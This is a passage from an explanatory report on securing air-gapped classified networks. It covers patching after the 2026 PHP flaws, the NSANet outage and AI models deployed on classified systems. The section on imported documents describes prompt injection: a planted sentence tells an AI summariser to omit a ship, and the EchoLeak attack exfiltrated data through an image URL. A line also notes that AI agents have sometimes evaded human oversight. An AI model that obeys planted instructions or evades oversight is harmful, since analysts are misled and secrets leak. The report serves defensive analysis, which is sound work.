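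ESET found no confirmed use of a covert channel in any publicly documented attack, and advised defenders to deal with USB drives before spending money on more exotic threats. That is good advice for most sites. But the evidence is biased toward USB attacks, because somebody may find an infected drive, while a covert channel leaves only the malware. The NSA's hidden radios and the Soviet typewriter bugs also show that intelligence services will go to great trouble to get a signal out of a building when the target is valuable enough.

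AI helps attackers use covert channels mostly by reducing how much data they have to send. If a model on the isolated machine could summarize the 5-megabyte report in one kilobyte, sending it at 10 bits a second would take 13 minutes instead of 46 days. Nobody has publicly demonstrated malware that uses a model to summarize files and then sends the summary over a covert channel. An attacker doesn't need AI to steal the most valuable small items, since a simple program can find a 256-bit key and send it at the same rate in 26 seconds. AI might also extend the range of these channels by improving signal recovery, though Deep-TEMPEST tested passive interception of a screen, not a covert channel.

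The cheapest defence is to keep phones, smartwatches and other electronics out of the room, because most of the receivers in this research have to be within a few metres. Secure facilities usually do this already. Removing loudspeakers, covering indicator lights and filtering the mains supply each close a few channels, and shielding against passive emanations also blocks the radio channels. All of these channels require malware on the computer, so every improvement in the handling of discs and drives also protects against them. A listener across the street can pick up passive emanations without malware, and only shielding or distance protects against that.

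## Finding and patching flaws in isolated systems

Patches reach an isolated network through the same diodes, guards and discs that attackers try to exploit. A site that imports little is safer from malware but falls behind on patches. AI makes this trade-off harder because models now find flaws faster than many organisations can fix them.

### How a patch gets in

An ordinary laptop can download a patch overnight, check that it is genuine and install it without help. On an isolated network, people have to manage each step:

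1. Someone learns that the patch exists, works out that the isolated network runs the affected software, and downloads the patch to a computer on the low side.
2. They check the publisher's digital signature, which shows that the file came from the publisher and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the file is harmless.
3. They send the file to the high side through a diode or guard, or carry it on a disc.
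4. Administrators install it on a copy of the network and see whether the programs that staff rely on still work.
5. They install it on the real network.
6. They restart the affected programs, which otherwise keep running the old code from memory, and confirm that the new version is in use.

The last step is harder than it sounds because a server can hold two copies of the same software. *PHP2Shell* (2026), a guide by the security firm Hacktron to the flaws described below in the programming language PHP, warns that the copy an administrator checks may not be the one that serves web pages.

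The other steps take time too. A patch often depends on other software, which a connected computer downloads automatically. If any of it is missing on the isolated network, somebody has to go back to the low side to get it. The software's maker can't log in to help and doesn't receive crash reports, which can reveal a bad patch within hours when they come from connected computers. The people doing the work need clearances, and a security officer may have to approve the change.

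For the same reasons, administrators put off larger upgrades. Newer software may require an online licence check, and certified equipment may need new approval if its software changes. Administrators may therefore keep using a working version after its maker stops supporting it, when even urgent patches may not be available.

Agencies can patch faster in an emergency if they accept a shutdown during working hours. In December 2020 the Pentagon shut down SIPRNet for several hours, starting in the late morning, to install urgent updates. An official quoted in Just the News' *Pentagon imposed emergency shutdown of computer network handling classified material* (2020) said that updates usually happened late at night or at weekends, and that a shutdown in the middle of a working day had never happened before. News of Russian hacking at other federal agencies had broken two days earlier, but the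 Pentagon didn't say whether the shutdown was connected to it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP. Closed networks have internal websites too. JWICS, for example, has an encyclopedia modelled on Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's software is written in PHP.

The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had known about an underlying flaw since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. At its request, the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's models on 30 July 2026. By 11 August, a Calif researcher had found a way to exploit the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both of the flaws that PHP eventually patched, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected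 to rise* (2026).

The first flaw occurs when PHP runs out of memory while handling a request and leaves half-finished data behind, which its clean-up code may then treat as valid. In the second, PHP keeps using memory after releasing it, so a later request can tamper with what is there. Either flaw may let an attacker who can send a request to the server run programs on it without logging in. Both flaws had been in PHP for decades. Wiz's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said exploiting them took a chain of steps at the edge of what humans could practically manage.

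This history is a problem for anyone who ranks patches by urgency. A sensible administrator would have given low priority to a bug that nobody could exploit, but two weeks of work with an AI model made it a top priority. Isolated networks probably have many such bugs, since their operators have the most reason to skip patches that look unimportant.

The fix took two months. PHP planned to release it on 22 October but released it a day early, after details leaked. The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued warnings the same day. NDTV Profit's *PHP Vulnerability* shows that the NSA and FBI published separate warnings hours apart but gave much the same advice, which was to install the patch immediately or take the affected system offline until it could be patched.

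The hurry was justified for systems on the internet. According to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said the company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws before the announcement, tens of thousands within 45 minutes of it, and then millions. Most of these attempts may have failed, since MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack by 23 October. CISA nevertheless gave civilian agencies until 29 October, eight days after the patch came out, to install it.

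The advice is harder to apply to a network that is already off the internet. Taking NSANet "offline" in the agencies' sense would have meant switching it off. But none of those millions of attempts could reach it from outside, so its operators, unlike a website's owner, could leave it running unpatched for a while and rely on its isolation.

Old systems were also harder to patch. The PHP team made full releases for version 8.2 and later, but for versions 7.4 to 8.1 it published only emergency fixes that users have to build into the software themselves. Hacktron lists no official fix for versions 5.4 to 7.3. A site running one of those would have to upgrade PHP and then repair any programs the upgrade broke.

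### The NSANet outage

On Tuesday 17 November, 27 days after the patch came out, NSANet went down. The NSA said only that it had experienced "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and that its critical capabilities still worked. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching for the PHP flaws had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected", according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA has not confirmed this, though several officials gave CNN a similar explanation.

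The agency first told staff to arrive at staggered times. That evening it told them to come in as normal, but within hours it closed its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, to all but essential personnel, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued*. CBS News reported the next day that the network was running again but that people feared it would fail if everybody signed on at once. Any recovery was brief. SBS News' *미 국가안보국 핵심 내부 통신망 사흘 넘게 '먹통'*, relaying CNN, says that staff repeatedly came in, could not log in and went home.

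The NSA suggested that other staff work from home, but according to Qubit's *Napok óta áll az amerikai hírszerzés egyik legfontosabb titkos hálózata* (2026), a former employee pointed out that most of them can't do their jobs there. Companies mostly avoid this drawback of isolation, since an accountant can often keep working with a laptop and a cloud account when the office network fails. An analyst whose work is all classified can't do any of it at home.

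The outage also reached the NSA's centre in Georgia, which supports intelligence and cyber operations in the Middle East, where the United States was at war with Iran. Officials there couldn't use NSANet to reach colleagues deployed in the region, according to CNN's *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations* (2026), which cites four sources for the disruption in Georgia. Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026) cites two sources who said that intelligence work at the site did not suffer. Both accounts can be true, because the staff had backup systems and other channels. A former senior official told CNN that, for example, an American official in a Middle Eastern capital who could not open a report on NSANet would get it another way.

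Most of the agency returned to normal on Friday 20 November. An official had admitted the day before that the repair was going "slower than expected". The network's age may be one reason. It has grown over several decades, and a former senior official told CNN that "it wasn't designed, it evolved" and that replacing it would take too much labour and money. It had failed during previous upgrades without making the news, although officials thought this outage was unusually long. NSA's *Q5 Preliminary Assessment of the Network Outage* (2000) examined an earlier failure, from 24 to 28 January 2000, when regional centres took over the essential work until headquarters recovered.

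Many of the agency's other networks kept running in November 2026. One of CNN's sources said wryly that they were so old and so heavily compartmented that the trouble didn't affect them. Compartments do limit how far a failure or an intruder can get. But the source didn't say whether these networks lacked PHP, had already received the patch or were still waiting for it. If they were still waiting, they kept running because they were unpatched, which also left them vulnerable.

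Officials found no sign of a cyberattack. Clayton told a House committee that he had a "very high level of confidence" in this because the outages that hit airlines, banks and the NSA that week had different causes, and none resembled known hacking techniques. Outsiders can't check the evidence, but a failed restart during maintenance explains the outage well enough without an attacker.

### A queue of open flaws

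The outage was the price of installing a patch, and the price of waiting is a longer list of open flaws. A result from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the average length of that list:

L = λW

Here λ is the number of patches that arrive each week, W is the average number of weeks from a patch's release to its installation, and L is the average number of published flaws still unpatched. By the same reasoning, if 60 customers enter a shop every hour and each stays ten minutes, the shop has ten customers in it on average.

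Suppose an isolated network needs four critical patches a week and each takes three weeks to install. Then 4 × 3 = 12 flaws are unpatched at any time. If AI triples the rate of discovery to 12 a week, 12 × 3 = 36 are unpatched. To get back to 12, the site would have to install each patch within one week.

Each installation can also cause an outage. If the chance is 1% per patch and the patches fail independently, the chance of at least one outage in a week with n patches is

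1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>

The chance of at least one outage in a week is 3.9% with four patches and 11.4% with twelve. The site should expect about six outages a year at twelve patches a week, compared with two at four. The inputs are invented because agencies don't publish theirs.

| Critical patches a week | Weeks to install | Open flaws | Chance of an outage each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 3.9% |
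| 12 | 3 | 36 | 11.4% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 11.4% with equally good testing |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 21.5% if hurried testing doubles the risk per patch |

Waiting longer doesn't reduce the number of patches the site eventually has to install. It helps only if the site uses the extra time for testing, or if other people find the bad patches first. A site could install a month's patches together and restart once, but if the network then failed to restart, administrators would have more patches to check as possible causes.

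Little's law also holds only if the site installs patches as fast as they arrive. If twelve patches arrive each week and the staff can install only eight, the backlog grows by four a week and reaches about 200 after a year. On the day NSANet failed, Senator Warner said that AI was forcing organisations to patch huge numbers of flaws at once on systems not built for that pace. OpenAI expects discoveries like the PHP flaws "to increase sharply in the coming months", so a calculation based on last year's rate would probably be too optimistic.

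One remedy is to tell operators about flaws earlier. OpenAI has proposed a process in which selected organisations learn of a serious flaw before the public does. They would be chosen partly by how long they need to act, which is a good argument for including the operators of isolated networks. Help Net Security reports that the distributors of the Linux operating system received the PHP patches early in this way. With two weeks' notice, the operators of a classified network could finish testing before most attackers knew what to look for. The drawback is that a flaw is more likely to leak as more people learn of it. Amazon's cloud business saw an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch came out.

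### Flaw-finding by the defenders

Suppliers' patches fix flaws in products that many customers share, but not flaws specific to one customer's network, such as an account with too many permissions. AI models can look for these flaws, as they did in AISI's two-week search of its research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes three methods for finding out what an attacker could do with an ordinary researcher's access.

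In the first method, a model read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws. This took little effort to set up and produced the most alarming reports, but many were wrong or exaggerated. Some described deliberate design choices, and others described problems that another part of the code already prevented. Senior engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method took the most human time, although it had looked like the least work.

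In the other two methods, the model tried to break in, either by itself or with a security researcher approving each action. Both methods found a five-step route by which one user could reach other users' data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in computing, excluding salaries. AISI fixed this flaw and others, including weaknesses in access permissions and its software supply chain.

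The search also tested the alarms. A basic commercial alert system detected none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of its cruder behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take over credentials. Operators of isolated networks could learn a lot from the same exercise, especially if they have never seen their alarms go off.

The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar case study that it carried out with AISI. Together with the two British pilot schemes on government systems, this study is fairly strong evidence that most government systems contain flaws that a model can find cheaply. The Mythos test on American classified systems seems to have had the same purpose.

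AISI's platform runs in a commercial cloud, where connecting a model is easy. An isolated site has to bring a model inside or build a copy of the network elsewhere, and the copy is sensitive because an attacker could use it to find the flaws. The site may not need the best model, since every model AISI tried found something worth fixing, and AISI thinks any recent one would probably help. The site can fix many of these flaws within a day because correcting a permission doesn't require a download from the low side. It still has to wait for suppliers to patch flaws in commercial software, and finding more of those adds to the backlog.

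### The time that isolation buys

The PHP episode supports the view that isolation buys time. Websites came under attack before the patch was even public. NSANet was apparently still installing it almost four weeks later, and there is no public sign that anyone had exploited the flaws there. A rough calculation shows why waiting can be reasonable. If the chance that an intruder gets into an isolated network is 2% a year, the chance that one arrives during any particular three-week wait is

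0.02 × 3/52 ≈ 0.12%.

In the example above, the chance of the patch causing an outage was 1%, about eight times as high. This justifies testing the patch properly first, but not skipping it, because an outage usually does far less harm than a theft of secrets.

Because patch delays overlap, there are always 12 or 36 other flaws open. An intruder who arrives at any point in the year will find some of them, and may need only one or two. A network can therefore be easy to take over all year, even if there is a good reason for each delay. The hardened test network that the Astra models took over lacked only that autumn's updates, though it isn't clear how much the missing patches mattered.

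Isolation is therefore a better reason to delay a patch by weeks than by years, and how many weeks depends on the network. Any of SIPRNet's many users could let an intruder in by accident, so its operators can't count on much extra time to patch. A laboratory with 30 computers and no outside link can reasonably spend a month testing a patch before installing it. On a standalone computer, the urgent patches are mostly those for the programs that open imported files.

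## AI models working inside classified networks

Agencies that are trying to keep hostile AI out of their classified networks are also installing AI on them. In May 2026, General Rudd of the NSA and Cyber Command told staff about a new task force meant to get powerful models onto the most highly classified networks sooner. It will assess how to safely deploy models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical knowledge.

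The immediate reason was the arrival of models like Mythos, which human defenders alone would struggle to keep up with. Katherine Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior cyber policy official, told a House committee in April that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were already using AI. She argued that the military also had to adopt it quickly and protect its own models from attack.

Agencies also have far more material than their staff can read. Some tasks now take days or weeks, and the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do them "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Published measurements are scarce. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Army captain Ryan Hetrick says an AI agent his team built cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another of the team's tools cut a reporting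 task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are big savings, but the figures come from the people who built the tools and don't show how often the answers were right.

### The programmes up to December 2026

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only advanced model the Pentagon relied on for classified work. Staff used it through systems such as Palantir's Maven. Anthropic then refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides are in court over that decision.

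On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Level 6 means Secret and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

How well the models work there is unknown. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had not disclosed the contract terms or its testing and safeguards. One of the eight companies, Reflection, had not yet released a model. The Pentagon had cited the 1.3 million users of its GenAI.mil platform as evidence of success. The platform had more than 1.7 million users by the end of August, but its ChatGPT and Grok tools are approved only for unclassified work, according to ExecutiveGov's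 *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September. He expected to finish that month and called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Parts of the NSA had the same problem in June, when they lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Cyber Command is building systems that let its operators switch between models, including foreign ones (Axios, 2026, *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*).

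The programmes kept growing in the autumn, and by October Army Cyber Command had AI agents working on the Army's part of the Pentagon's information network. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, in line with a presidential order on terminology, but the office's existing programmes continued (The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026)).

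### Installing a model

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte. Through a data diode that carries one gigabit a second, the transfer would take

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. The harder problem is getting hold of the file, because companies prefer to run their best models in data centres that the government has approved for secrets and connected to its closed networks. Oracle has ten cloud regions for the American government and its customers, and supports work at Secret, at Top Secret and in special access programs (Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). CoreWeave and Leidos announced a similar AI cloud for the intelligence agencies in July, according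 to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. In this setting, "cloud" means computers that many offices share over a closed network, with no connection to the internet.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one such arrangement. The agreement excluded the NSA and similar agencies unless they signed a separate one. OpenAI runs its own safety filters, keeps engineers with clearances involved, and does not put its models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field. A laboratory that wants a model on a single-site network or a standalone computer will therefore usually need an open-weight one.

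AI software also tends to depend on outside services. It may download files, send performance data to its maker, or send its answers to a second model elsewhere for grading. An engineer's guide on tianpan.co (2026) recommends blocking all outgoing connections to see what breaks. The network's operators then have to supply a local replacement for each service the software can no longer reach.

An agency has to import, test and approve each new version of a model before using it on a classified network, and Michael said that the leading model changes every month, or maybe every week. AISI found that open-weight models lag behind the leading models by roughly four months on individual hacking skills. If approval takes that long, the agency's defenders may get a model no better at those skills than one an attacker can download.

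### Retrieval and permissions

A newly installed model contains none of the agency's secrets. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with each question. For example, if the report on the foreign port is now on the Secret network and an analyst asks which ships have used the eastern pier since March, the software would retrieve the report and include it with the question.

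1. When the report arrived, software split it into passages and stored them in an index, along with its marking and a list of who may read it.
2. The software checks who the analyst is and excludes every passage the analyst may not read.
3. From the rest, it picks the few passages closest in meaning to the question.
4. The model reads those passages and writes an answer with references to them.
5. The software clears the passages from the model's working memory. The weights haven't changed, so the model retains nothing.

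The check in step 2 can follow an exact rule. The analyst may see a passage only if

level(passage) ≤ clearance(analyst), and
compartments(passage) ⊆ compartments(analyst).

The symbol ⊆ means that the analyst must have access to every compartment the passage belongs to. Need to know is harder to express as a rule because it depends on the analyst's current work. In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Brian Raymond, whose company Unstructured sells software for preparing such data, says analysts can retrieve only what their job function allows. That holds only if the permissions are correct.

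### The plan to train on classified data

Training adjusts a model's weights slightly with each document, so the model can later use what it has learned without looking the document up. In early 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. An American defence official expected this to make the models more accurate at certain tasks, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

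The companies would train a copy of the model in a data centre accredited for secret work. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that the Pentagon intended to test the training first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The Pentagon has not announced that training on classified data has begun.

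| | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secret is | In a document store | In the model's weights |
| Who can get at it | People on the document's access list | Potentially anyone who can use the model |
| How to remove it | Delete it from the store and the index | Go back to a copy that never saw it and retrain |
| Main benefit | Current answers with references | Better handling of specialised material |

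If the agency learns that a source was lying, it can withdraw the source's reports from a document store the same day, but removing what a trained model learned from them could take weeks of computing.

### One account for every compartment

Retrieval software has to read every document it covers to build its index, so it often has its own account with access to all of them. Suppose a network has 40 compartments and a typical analyst can read two. An intruder who steals the analyst's password can read those two, while one who takes over the retrieval software can read all 40. A programming mistake in the permission check could also expose all 40, even without an intruder.

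Retrieval also makes overly broad permissions riskier. With an AI search tool, a SIPRNet user can ask an ordinary question and turn up files they have no need to know about and would not otherwise have found. Anyone who has taken over the user's account can do the same, and a few well-chosen questions attract less attention than copying whole folders.

### Instructions in an imported document

Suppose someone knows that American analysts collect reports on the port. Below the table of ship positions in one report, they add a sentence telling any AI system that summarises it to leave out a particular ship. The importing guard converts the file to plain text, finds no code and lets it into the classified network. Weeks later an analyst asks the model about the pier, and the model treats the sentence as an instruction and omits the ship from its answer. This attack works without any data leaving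 the network, so a data diode does not prevent it.

Stealing data through hidden instructions is harder on a closed network. In 2025 the security firm Aim Labs demonstrated an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. An attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email and put internal data into the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the data to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected. On a closed network, the image request would fail because it couldn't reach the attacker's server. The model could still put secret data in a document that somebody later sends to the low side, and the guard and the human reviewer would have to catch it.

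Models have become better at ignoring planted instructions. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that such instructions succeeded against its web-browsing agent in 23.6% of tests without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November the figure for a newer model was about 1%, though in a different test. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, found that attacks adapted to the defences got past most of the 12 published defences tested more than 90% of the time.

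Nobody has published a test like this on a classified network. Isolation should help, because attackers adapt by watching what works and can't see an isolated model's answers. However, the Pentagon is installing models closely related to commercial products. An adversary can try instructions on the public version of ChatGPT or Grok until one works reliably, then plant it where an analyst will collect it.

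### Answers more secret than their sources

An AI system's answer can be more sensitive than any of the documents it draws on. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave MeriTalk the example of a military AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supplies, equipment readiness and deployments. If someone asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days, the system produces a list of the force's weak points that no single document contained. The example is hypothetical, and Lee's division sells security products, but the maintenance records on the Air Force's Cloud One pose the same problem.

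The obvious way to mark an answer is to give it the highest level, and all the compartments, of the documents used. This rule fails when the combination deserves a higher level than any of its parts. Officials can't check every combination beforehand either, since even 1,000 documents form

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

pairs, before anyone considers groups of three or more. Software may eventually help. In October Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools, with a limited version due within 180 days, which means early April 2027. Until such tools work, the person who asked the question has to notice that the answer needs a higher marking.

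### Secrets in the weights

Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that if the whole Defense Department used one model trained on secrets, staff could get answers based on information they weren't cleared to see. The public probably wouldn't see the secrets, because the military would have its own version of the model, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

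Models can memorise a large part of a text in their training data. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and other universities found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. A model would probably memorise less of a classified report, because the book and quotations from it appear many times in ordinary training data, and repetition strengthens memorisation. But some secrets, such as the range of a missile, may also appear in hundreds of documents, and a reader needs only the number, not the exact wording.

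Developers can train a model to refuse certain questions, but the information stays in the weights, and people often find wordings that get around a refusal. A cautious agency would classify a trained model at the same level as the most highly classified document in its training data, and would require users to have access to every compartment the data came from.

### Defences

The simplest fix for a retrieval account that can read every document is to run each search with the analyst's own permissions. The document store then blocks access to anything the analyst couldn't open directly, even if the retrieval software has a bug. Some software still has to read the documents to build the index, and the index needs the same protection as the documents.

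Agencies could also train a separate model for each compartment. This contains leaks well but becomes impractical when people need to combine compartments. Ten compartments can be combined in 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 ways, and an analyst who works across three of them needs a model trained on exactly those three. With retrieval, one model that hasn't been trained on any of the compartments can serve every combination. This is a strong argument for using retrieval by default and training models only for skills that don't depend on particular secrets, such as recognising types of ship.

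Limiting a model's tools reduces the harm that prompt injection can do. The programmer Simon Willison warned in 2025 against giving an AI system what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and the ability to communicate with the outside. Isolating the network restricts outside communication, and an agency can restrict it further by not letting the model send messages or queue files for release to the low side. Allowing the model only to read documents and answer questions also prevents it from deleting a database, though it can still mislead an analyst.

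Army Cyber Command gives its AI agents limited powers at first. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says the command treats each agent like a new human operator, who is "only allowed to do so much". The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the agents began in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, before working on the real network. In October a human was still overseeing all their work, though the command plans to relax this gradually (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)). Caution is sensible because AI agents have sometimes evaded human oversight, in tests and in real incidents. But people who check a fast agent's work all day may start to skim, as release officers do.

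Logs should record each question, the passages retrieved and the answer, under the name of the person who asked. An alarm can then go off when an analyst who normally retrieves 40 documents a day retrieves 4,000. If the log names only the retrieval software's account, those retrievals can't be told apart from everyone else's. The log is at least as revealing as an analyst's web searches, so it needs protection too.

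Intrusion-detection software can also produce too many alarms. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says the service's AI monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity at a success rate of roughly 90%. If the platform examined a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and raised a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events, it would catch about nine of the ten, but staff would have to find them among about 1,000 false alarms. Pugh gave no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how useful the platform is.

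### The case for air-gapped AI

In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue that sensitive organisations should run AI on networks with no outside connection. Both are researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded defence research centre, and the Air Force's AI programme sponsored the work. They point out that a company running a model over the internet can see everything its customers ask, and they cite Samsung, whose private source code leaked through ChatGPT. They also warn of prompt injection and of hidden biases that could influence reports or decisions.

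The argument for isolation is convincing for leaks like Samsung's, because questions put to a model on an isolated network can't reach an outside company. It is weaker for the other risks. Planted instructions arrive in imported documents, hidden biases arrive in the model's weights, and isolation doesn't correct permissions that are too generous, so an air-gapped model needs the same permission checks and limits on tools as any other.

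Isolated sites may also have to accept weaker models. Galois, a research company, tried local open-weight models of 20 to 70 billion parameters on a technical project and reported in *Privacy vs Power* that they often strayed from instructions, wrote faulty code and interpreted images poorly. The best open-weight models of 2026 are much closer to the leading closed ones, but a site with one ordinary computer would still have to use a small model. Poor image reading is a serious drawback for analysts who work with maps and satellite pictures.

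Poor tools can also tempt people to break the rules. One American official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official was complaining about an unclassified platform, but people with slow classified tools may also be tempted to use their home computers, and typing a secret into one would bypass all of the classified network's protections.

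### Information that no model can reach

Keeping a file on paper protects it from a hostile model on the network but also prevents a helpful model from searching it. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, calls the general problem a Catch-22, because giving AI more data creates security risks and giving it less makes it less useful.

The Pentagon already has a great deal of material on paper. An Air Force notice put its hard-copy backlog at about 140 million pages, ExecutiveGov reports. One person reading a page a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 1,300 years to finish. Once somebody scanned the pages, a model could search them in seconds, but so could an intruder who had taken over the retrieval software.

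Putting a file within a model's reach is much easier than taking it out again. An office can scan a paper file onto the network in an afternoon. To remove it later, the office would have to find every copy, index entry, backup and log that contains part of it, and replace any model trained on the file.

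## How paper records are kept and how they leak

Staff who keep secrets on paper must do by hand much of what a network does automatically, such as checking who may read a file and recording where it has gone. American rules cover every stage of this work but leave a surprising amount to each office's judgement.

### The life of a Top Secret document

Suppose the analyst who has been following the foreign port writes a Top Secret assessment that draws on a human source, and the office wants to keep it only on paper. The Department of the Air Force's *Information Security Program* (2022), a Pentagon manual with Air Force additions, requires the analyst to date each draft, mark it as a working paper at the right classification and lock it up like a finished document. After 180 days, or as soon as a draft leaves the office, all the rules for finished documents apply. Used printer ribbons also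 count as working papers. Copiers, fax machines and electronic typewriters may retain text, so a cleared person has to inspect them before they leave the building.

Most analysts would write the assessment on a computer and print it. An intruder on the network could copy the file before it is printed, and parts of it may survive afterwards in a temporary file, a backup or the printer's memory. To keep the assessment away from hackers entirely, the analyst has to write it by hand, on a typewriter, or on a standalone computer with its own printer.

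Companies that work for the government must follow stricter rules for tracking classified documents than government offices do. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information*, companies must normally number every Top Secret item and every copy, appoint control officials and keep a continuous chain of receipts. The Code's *Safeguarding* rules require government offices to keep records of access, copying and inventory only where locks, guards and vetting are not enough to deter and detect unauthorised access.

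The Air Force used to require a registry of Top Secret documents and a full yearly inventory, but in 2022 it left both up to each commander. After a large leak in April 2023, the Department of Defense (2023) told offices in a memo that they must have a Top Secret control officer and a system of accountability. An official quoted by Task & Purpose admitted that the published policy made these officers optional. That June the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered their appointment. Yet the manual that the Department of the Air Force (2025) was still using two years later let the head of each office choose whether to appoint one, for example to keep account of Sigma 14, a category of nuclear weapon data that the Pentagon also bars from SIPRNet.

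The assessment next goes into a government-approved safe, a vault or a specially built secure room. A safe must have one of three further protections: inspection by a cleared employee every two hours, an alarm that brings guards within 15 minutes, or a high-grade lock along with other layers of security around the safe. The combination is Top Secret, and the office normally has to change it when somebody who knows it no longer needs access.

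A sheet kept with the safe shows when people opened and locked it, but not which document they took out or which pages they read. Authorised staff may photocopy a document as often as their work requires unless the agency that wrote it forbids copying. Each copy needs the same protection as the original.

A courier taking a copy to another base carries it in two layers of wrapping. Only the inner layer shows the classification, so that nobody who sees the package can tell it is worth stealing. Secret papers can go by registered mail, but Top Secret papers can't go by post or commercial carrier. The courier has to keep the package under constant protection and deliver it directly. The recipient checks it for tampering and acknowledges receipt. A contractor's courier on a commercial flight may let airport staff X-ray the package but not open it.

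Where an Air Force office does keep a registry, two people compare it with the shelves every year, one of them from outside the control officer's chain of command. They must see each document, or a record that somebody destroyed it or transferred it. Libraries with large holdings may limit the check to documents that people used in the past year and a tenth of the rest. If they choose that tenth at random each time, the chance that an unused document goes unchecked for five years is

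0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 59%.

Someone who steals an old file may therefore have years before anybody misses it.

When staff no longer need the assessment, they burn, pulp or shred it. The NSA's standard for paper shredders limits particles to 1 mm by 5 mm, or about 12,000 pieces from a letter-size page. AI may help people reassemble the long strips from a cheap office shredder, but it probably couldn't recover much from a bag of particles that small, mixed from hundreds of pages. Contractors need two authorised people to destroy a Top Secret document and must keep the destruction record for two years.

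### Bugs in typewriters

Using a typewriter would keep the assessment off computers, but spies have bugged typewriters too. In the 1980s, the NSA found bugs in 16 IBM Selectrics from the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. A Selectric prints with a metal ball, which a set of moving arms turns and tilts to bring the right character to the paper. Soviet engineers hid magnetic sensors in a hollowed-out bar that ran across the machine, according to the NSA's history of the operation, code-named GUNMAN. The sensors detected the arms' movements, which showed roughly which key the typist had pressed. The bug stored eight characters at a time, then sent them by radio to a listening post.

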